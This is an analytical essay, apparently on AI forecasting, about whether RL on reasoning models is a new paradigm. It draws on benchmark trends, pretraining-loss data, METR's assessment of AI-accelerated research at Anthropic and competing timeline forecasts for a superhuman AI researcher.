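CISPO and GSPO are the hardest variants to classify. GSPO limits updates according to the probability of a whole answer instead of each token. Both variants are better described as engineering gains unless the higher fitted ceilings they reached in the early ScaleRL tests reappear across many models and tasks. Those ceilings would make them new paradigms under a literal reading of the definition, but the estimates were uncertain, and both variants learn from the same graded problems as GRPO and start from the same base models.

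RL on long agent tasks is harder to classify. It could be called engineering because GLM-5 and similar models use a modified GRPO, automatic graders and environments that people or programs have to build, and o1-style RL already used less expensive forms of these resources. It could also be called a new paradigm because engineers now care about different quantities, as they did when solid-state components replaced valves. Agent developers worry about how many steps a model can take, how well it recovers from mistakes, and how much each environment costs. A model that runs its own tests also gets information during an attempt that no contest problem would give it.

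On present evidence, agent RL is mostly an extension of the o1 paradigm. That assessment could change if a scaling study held the number of tasks and the total compute fixed, made the attempts 10 and then 100 times as long, and found that performance on new tasks kept rising. Experience within an attempt would then be a separate resource from tasks and compute. Learning from the consequences of real work, without anyone building a grader, would be a much clearer break from the o1 paradigm, as would the continual learning that Lambert and Tworek describe.

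### Recognising a paradigm in time

One objection is that people recognise paradigms only afterwards. Kuhn thought that no set of rules could compel scientists to choose one, and Gundlach and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the same in AI. An innovation whose value grows with scale may look modest in a small experiment, and could even make a small model worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until the developer has enough compute to use it, so researchers with small budgets would be unable to spot it.

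The objection is much stronger for slopes than for resources. OpenAI's first charts of o1 showed accuracy rising with both training compute and test-time compute, and Amodei called the approach a new paradigm within five months. Nobody needed to know the slope at large scale to see that developers could improve models with a new resource.

For slopes, the sensible approach is to assign a probability to each explanation and update it as results come in. In the earlier example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the slope has doubled and a 90% chance that the method is just more efficient, because efficiency gains are much more common. The developer then runs the same method at $C = 100$ and it scores 38, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. That result is about 3.3 times as likely if the slope has doubled, which raises the probability of a doubled slope only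 to 27%. A second run with the same score would raise it to 55%, and a third to 80%.

A different objection is that enough small gains amount to a change in kind. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times each multiply to a gain of more than ten times, about what Epoch AI estimated for reasoning. Improvements overlap in practice, so it would take more than thirteen, and nearer 19 if they overlapped as much as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Based on Amodei's description of how often companies find such gains, even 19 is plausible within a few years.

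Dosi and Nelson quote Bernard de Mandeville, who made a version of this point in 1714. He wrote that people credited the design of the great warships of his day to individual genius, when it came from generations of shipbuilders with ordinary abilities. Such a ship could do things its predecessors could not, though no single step had been radical. Likewise, an AI agent that works reliably for a week would be different in kind from one that fails after ten minutes, even if only engineering separated them. The objection is right about what a model can do, but the distinction between methods still matters because a forecaster needs to know whether the same sort of engineering can continue or is about to reach a limit.

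Small gains can also make a new paradigm possible, as ordinary improvements to pretraining seem to have done for RL on reasoning. The history of computing suggests that new paradigms can also sustain what looks like ordinary progress. Dosi and Nelson describe how computing improved fairly steadily over a long period, across several different families of devices. A smooth trend in AI capability could therefore include several changes of paradigm.

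## What the capability record since 2024 shows

Language models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, on most measures that cover both periods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the growth rate increasing by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

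Reasoning models could still be the cause of a change dated to April, even though OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September, because a one-off jump in scores can shift the apparent date. Suppose that on the day o1-preview appears, the index jumps by 3 points and its growth steepens from 8 to 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 3/7 of a year before the jump, or about five months. A fit made of two joined lines would therefore put the change around April even if both the jump and the faster growth began in September.

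Part of the 90% acceleration at the break is a recovery from an unusually slow year, although how slow that year was is uncertain. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo at 127.3 in April 2024, a gain of 1.5 points in 13 months. By December 2024, o1 had reached 142.3. But GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 133.

Epoch AI tested the break more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the test. A separate trend line for reasoning models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests.

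The fourth was WeirdML V2, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools. Developers hadn't aimed much RL at that kind of task, so we would expect this result if RL caused the speed-up elsewhere. But the test had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

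Epoch AI did not credit the speedup to RL alone, because heavier RL, longer chains of thought and greater spending on inference all arrived within a few months of one another. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted the scores nearly as well as the two straight lines did, so it is unclear from the record to April 2026 whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so work that is harder to check may have improved less.

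The faster trend continued into 2026. Epoch AI's ECI scores are 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025), 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Scores rose about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5, compared with about 12 from o1 to GPT-5. The ECI therefore shows no slowdown, but each score is uncertain by around 3 points, so the difference between the two rates isn't good evidence of a further acceleration.

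### Scores that rose while pretraining loss stood still

Benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't show how much of a gain came from RL and how much from a better base model. Pretraining loss can help because developers measure it before RL begins. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on a held-out set of the company's own code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model, the one that began to produce groundbreaking results when his colleagues gave it open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

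Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objecting that loss doesn't depend on RL. He published Anthropic's losses and listed both companies' losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table gives some of these figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

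| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
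| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while pretraining loss barely changed. Nearly all of that gain must have come from changes after pretraining, including RL and the longer answers that RL makes useful. Anthropic gained 10.5 points in the same way between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

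GPT-4.5, which wasn't a reasoning model, gives a rough idea of how much pretraining alone raised scores. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed to reduce its loss by about 0.06 to gain o3's 22 points through pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, so that reduction would have taken nearly three years. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months. The comparison relies on one pair of models, which may also have differed in their fine-tuning, but the gap between the two timespans is large.

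Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Although Pachocki emphasized pretraining, he had already acknowledged that loss does not capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This probably understates pretraining's contribution. A company can use better pretraining methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, then spend the savings on RL and longer answers. The chart doesn't show those savings.

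A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may also hide some progress. Zvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, although the chart shows the two models almost level. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three came after it.

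### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the published figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to using little held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem than it sounds, because every model predicts the same text, so any oddities in it affect them all. It would matter more if the code in the set resembled some models' training data more than others'. The known change of tokenizer came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

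Anthropic's losses are a partial check on Ord's suspicion, since they come from a different company and different data. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of 0.063 in 37 months. The unreleased model of November 2026 was another 0.025 lower after seven more months, about twice the earlier rate. The later rate may be overstated, because that model hadn't gone through the delay between training and release. Since progress accelerated at both companies, OpenAI's acceleration is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but Anthropic's data show nothing close to a sevenfold increase.

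According to 机器之心, METR observed no acceleration in the ECI comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss, which METR estimated at four to ten times. The AECI figures show the same mismatch. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141. If each 0.01 drop had raised the AECI as much as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, pretraining alone would have added 50 points. The actual gain was 27.4 points, including whatever RL added.

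RL may have contributed less in 2026 than in 2025, with better pretraining making up the difference. That would bear directly on whether RL is slowing, but other explanations fit too. A given fall in loss on OpenAI's code may improve scores on a broad set of benchmarks less than it did in 2025, or the chart may exaggerate the fall, as Ord suspects. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks that smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some of the code is inherently unpredictable.

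Anthropic's releases count against the idea that post-training had stopped producing gains. Fable 5.1, two months after Fable 5, had almost the same loss but scored 4.7 points higher. Both models are recent, so Anthropic had probably already used a great deal of RL on them.

### One RL effect, arriving twice

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed in November 2026 that the record makes more sense when each company is considered separately. In this view, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Both speedups may be the same effect of RL, which would have reached its full influence at Anthropic more than a year after it did at OpenAI.

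Kaplan's figures give this some support. After the jump to o1, OpenAI's released models gained 6.5 points in four months (about 20 a year), then 27.4 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (about 17 a year). That looks like one change in 2024 and a fairly steady pace since. Anthropic's released models gained 36.9 points in the 19 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 5.5. They started that period well behind o3 and ended about level with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a good part of Anthropic's faster growth was catching up.

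The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the publicly available one. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732, for which Anthropic had no score. If progress on OpenAI's internal models has sped up since mid-2026, its released models wouldn't yet show it.

The company-by-company reading also has to account for Anthropic's unreleased models. 机器之心 gives their scores as 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. This gain of 10.5 points in about three months equals Anthropic's gain in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Loss did not change during the earlier gain, but it fell from 0.238 to 0.225 during the later one, so pretraining was improving then too.

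### METR's account of Anthropic

METR offers a rival account, attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI in research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The company also showed them internal data on pretraining, RL, training compute and the scores of unreleased models.

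METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

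Unreleased models strongly affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. He says that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to believe. Three models from a few months are still a short record for establishing a trend.

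METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's earlier pace is 1 and its present pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72. Without AI, the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. At the low end of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3 times, the same 80% would mean that AI had added about a quarter to the earlier pace.

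The 80% figure is a judgement with little public evidence behind it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves, in informal polls and interviews, as about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. If those answers were accurate, most of the extra productivity wasn't making the models improve faster, because their scores were rising only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or the work it speeds up may not be what limits progress. METR itself found the answers hard to interpret.

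METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. In December, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had passed that mark by May 2025. Anthropic has evidently improved its models a great deal without record-size training runs.

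But METR's finding doesn't exclude faster growth in the compute that companies can use to try out ideas. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and left open how much came from AI.

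Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how METR weighed all this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement on the point in dispute.

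METR had not strongly expected this result. A German translation of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on compute. METR's staff also disagreed after seeing the evidence. They listed reasons they might have overestimated the speed-up, including that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which is close to nostalgebraist's point.

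### What would separate the two accounts

The disagreement is mainly about 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and RL could be one of them. It also thinks AI's contribution has grown since. The two accounts can overlap, because engineers can use AI to build RL environments and repair graders. In that case, AI would be speeding up research, and much of the benefit would be reaching the models through RL.

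Pretraining loss gives the best public evidence so far. Developers measure it before RL starts, so a late arrival of RL doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast after April 2026. Something besides RL also improved, but it need not have been AI assistance. Pachocki attributes the faster fall in OpenAI's loss mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

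A more direct test would compare the losses of successive pretraining methods at the same training compute, then compare RL methods the same way on a single base model. If nostalgebraist is right, most of Anthropic's extra gain since late 2025 should appear in the RL comparison, starting when the company greatly expanded its RL. If AI is speeding up research in general, both comparisons should show faster improvement. Anthropic has the data, and METR saw at least some of it.

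The two accounts also predict different paths. A late arrival of RL would change the pace once, whereas if AI is responsible and better models give more help, the pace should keep rising. Suppose Anthropic's AECI is now growing by 29 points a year. Under the first account, it would gain 29 points over the next year. Under the second, growth might climb steadily to 43 points a year by the end of it, for a gain of 36. The two paths would be 7 points apart after a year but less than 2 points apart after six months, which is smaller than the usual uncertainty in one ECI score. The next one or two releases are therefore unlikely to settle the question.

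Comparing companies could also help identify the cause. If RL is the cause, each developer should go through one doubling soon after it scales up RL, even if its researchers rely little on AI. If AI assistance is the cause, the companies with the strongest internal models should move further ahead of the rest. METR's lower figure for all developers is compatible with either explanation, since some developers scaled up RL before October 2025 and some have weaker internal models.

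A company could get the cleanest evidence by withholding its strongest internal model from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their gains in training efficiency with those of teams that kept it. The experiment would be expensive, and ideas would leak between the groups, but it would measure productivity instead of relying on employees' guesses about their own.

### Shorter tasks in real work

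All these trends rest largely on benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving at real work. His evidence is data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2026 on tasks their researchers gave to AI.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview completes tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. Others have extended the series by converting ECI scores into task lengths, since about five points have corresponded to a doubling. Inside the companies, models reached the same 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The converted scores implied roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

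Some of this gap comes from how METR measures time. Its figures are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of the time. Adjusting for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't change the growth rate. At five ECI points per doubling, a 33-fold gap equals about 25 points, so at 15 points a year, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up for such gaps. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied.

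That part of the evidence covers one company and about four months, and it also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give to AI. As models improve, researchers are likely to hand over vaguer and harder work, including tasks that would take a person no longer than the old ones. The success rate at a given length could then stay level while the models got better. Selection can also raise the success rate, if people learn which tasks fail and stop delegating them.

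METR's summary includes a point against Naam. Its staff listed several reasons they might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Both observations can be true, because a model that reliably completes many short tasks can save a company a lot of time even if it can't finish a long one.

Still, Naam's objection fits Epoch AI's warning. A researcher's daily work includes unclear instructions and results that no program can grade, and RL has improved models least in these areas. The speed-up since 2024 is well established for programming and mathematics, but its size in ordinary work is much less certain. OpenAI could measure it by giving each new model the same full archive of tasks that OpenAI researchers have already completed and having experts judge the results. Changes in what people choose to delegate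 would then no longer affect the trend.

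## What a slowdown in RL would do to forecasts

The companies may take years to publish the comparisons that would settle these questions, but forecasters have to give dates now. A forecaster who thinks RL is slowing can lower the slope of the capability trend, assume a limit on how fast compute grows, or estimate the chance that a new method takes over in time, but each approach needs an input that nobody knows well.

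### From a view of RL to a number

The most direct way to model a slowdown is to lengthen the doubling time of METR's time horizon. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models and 7 months for the older trend. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR can measure reliably with its current tasks. At the faster pace, the time horizon doubles 12/3.5, or 3.43, times in a year and reaches $16 \times 2^{3.43} \approx 172$ hours. At the slower pace, it doubles 1.71 times and reaches about 52 hours.

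Estimates of the recent pace also differ. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time in 2025 at around 135 days, between the other two estimates.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 172 hours | 1,855 hours | 12 months |
| 135 days | 104 hours | 679 hours | 15 months |
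| 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours | 24 months |

If the time horizon doubles every 7 months instead of every 3.5, models take twice as long to reach tasks of any given length. The gap between the two forecasts also widens, from a factor of 3.3 after one year to nearly 11 after two. A gradual slowdown would produce a forecast between them. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months for another six months and then every 7 months, it would be about 95 hours after a year.

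A time horizon of a given number of hours is harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used to estimate the time horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists this estimate among the method's "huge weaknesses", because the right figure is unclear and there may not be a finite one.

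A limit on compute affects the trend less directly. Once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, its growth falls from about 1,000-fold a year to about fourfold, by Epoch AI's figures. The effect on capabilities depends on how much of the earlier progress came from the faster growth.

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, with 8 of them coming from growth in RL compute. If that contribution falls to a fifth, or 1.6 points, the total falls to 8.6 points a year. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, roughly the recent ratio, the doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 7. If RL compute supplied only 3 of the 15 points, the same cut lowers the total to 12.6, and the doubling time is still under 5 months. Forecasters who agree about the compute limit can therefore still disagree about whether the old trend will return.

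To include the possibility of a new method, a forecaster needs an arrival rate. If new paradigms arrive at random, once every $\tau$ years on average, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

With an average of four years between paradigms, the chance of a new one arriving within two years is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. But if a new paradigm takes a year to scale up before it noticeably improves the best models, it has to arrive in the first year to affect a two-year forecast, and the chance of that is 22%.

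The four-year average is little better than a guess. Freethink's list of four breakthroughs since 2012 implies one about every three and a half years, which gives a 44% chance of another within two years. Greenblatt counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that massively broke the trend, which gives an 18% chance over the same period. Freethink's list includes reasoning models, but Greenblatt's count does not.

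Even with an agreed list of paradigms, four events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If there were exactly four paradigms in 16 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from 1.6 to 15 years. The chance of another within two years could then be anywhere from 13% to 72%. The rate may also be changing. Many more people are now looking for new methods, with far more computing power, but researchers may already have found the easiest ones.

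### How earlier forecasts have done

The limited public evidence supports Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached parity within two months, though other leading companies haven't published comparable figures. Epoch AI also suggested that capability progress might slow down afterwards. Growth in the ECI hasn't slowed so far, but the suggestion was too cautious to count as a wrong prediction. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the company's research data. Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

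*METR Time Horizons* made a firmer prediction from much the same reasoning. Its best guess was that the RL speed-up was temporary, and that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to a 7-month doubling time in 2027. Even after the slowdown, time horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would have been without two years at the faster pace.

The 2026 part of that prediction looks wrong. The essay did say it could be wrong if AI became useful enough to speed up AI research. It said that if the fast trend continued, AI might double the pace of research inside the companies by early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling more than a year before that, although not all of it was due to AI. Pretraining also improved faster in 2026. The essay may therefore have been right that RL compute couldn't keep growing so quickly, but wrong about capabilities because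 other sources of progress grew.

Ord expects added compute to become about half as important to progress, which suggests longer timelines. But he predicted only a slight slowdown for 2026, which is too small to test. If growth had fallen from 15 to 13.5 ECI points a year, the index would be 1.5 points lower after a year than it would otherwise have been, which is half the usual uncertainty in a single score.

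His claim is also mainly about cost, and there is some new evidence on that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives $2,400 for October. Over roughly the same period, agents went from working 3.1 eight-hour days for each researcher's day to working 5.7. Spending seems to have grown about fourfold while working time less than doubled, so an hour of agent work may have become more expensive, as Ord would expect. The comparison is loose because the spending figures are for the median researcher, while the working time is for the whole organisation. An hour of agent work may also achieve more than it did in August.

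Some people have also expected too much from RL. In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back at arguments that larger RL runs might produce a time horizon of 8 hours by then. Progress that year had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased their use of RL. A forecast of capabilities based on RL alone could have been too high in 2025 and too low in 2026.

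### 2027 or 2050

The AI Futures Project's timelines had hardly moved in August, but they are much shorter in its latest forecast, published on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

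METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up the company's progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, which matches METR's central figures. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then extended several trends to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. If research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The group also has a larger model in which automation speeds up further progress. The runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up give a median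 arrival date of February 2027, or somewhat later if they must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

None of these methods depends on a particular view of RL, but they assume that the recent pace will continue or increase, and RL could matter a great deal to whether it does. On nostalgebraist's account, RL had the same effect at Anthropic that it had at OpenAI in 2024, only later. The frontier hasn't reached four times its original pace, which one might expect if AI assistance had doubled the pace again after RL did. If AI accounts for only 20% of Anthropic's acceleration, it has raised the company's pace to about 1.2 times the historical rate. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so 1.2 would give little reason to change a forecast.

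However, that account would remove only part of the case for 2027. The straight-line projection of research taste doesn't depend on further acceleration, and it gives about the same date whether RL or AI assistance produced the current pace. The date would be later if RL had caused a one-time jump, or if its contribution faded once RL compute could no longer grow as quickly.

OpenAI's survey of 101 of its research employees suggests that coding agents increase overall progress less than 1.7-fold. The company asked employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as a full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold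 increase in overall progress is much bigger than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity, because experiments also need compute. The two companies may differ, though, and employees' guesses about their own tools are weak evidence.

The public also can't check most of what METR saw. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Zvi thinks shorter timelines are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Companies could also slow RL themselves. After a security incident involving Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its RL work while it strengthened security and monitoring.

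A panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters gave far later dates in a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

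Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's standard requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive long before AI meets that standard. But the AI Futures Project's forecast for automating all white-collar work uses a similar standard, and it is still very far from the panel's forecast. An expert who held both median views would give only a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

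The published results don't mention RL, but the panel's short-term forecasts match the pace of progress from before reasoning models. When the survey began, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Over those eight months or so, doubling every 7 months, as before reasoning models, gives 3.4 hours, while doubling every 3.5 months gives 7.9.

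On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's November figure of about four hours is above both medians. The panel's longer forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert named 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching 8 hours, which implies little more than one doubling in the three or four years after 2026. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored this way, but a forecaster who starts from the old trend needs some reason to expect it to return.

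### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

The chance of a new paradigm within two years is 39% if the past rate of discovery continues. If AI doubled that rate, to one paradigm every two years, the chance would rise to 63%. Several tests in 2026 were designed to measure how close AI is to doing original research.

In the "shadow evaluations" of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tabular data was built for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional money for experiments. The graders gave its two papers 2 and 1 out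 of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and proposed ideas much like those the original researchers had started with. This surprised the project's collaborators, because 9 of the 11 who made a prediction on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement about their own results. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and each finished with more than half of its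 $3,000 unspent.

This way of working is particularly bad for finding a new paradigm. Some of the most valuable changes in AI look modest in small experiments and improve with scale, so an agent that drops an idea after one weak test will miss them. The results also conflict with an assumption behind February 2027, the earliest of the 2027 dates. In the median run that gives this date, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

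Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. R&D World adds that members of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, it could serve as a grader for RL. They can't tell whether theirs could, because both papers were bad and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft.

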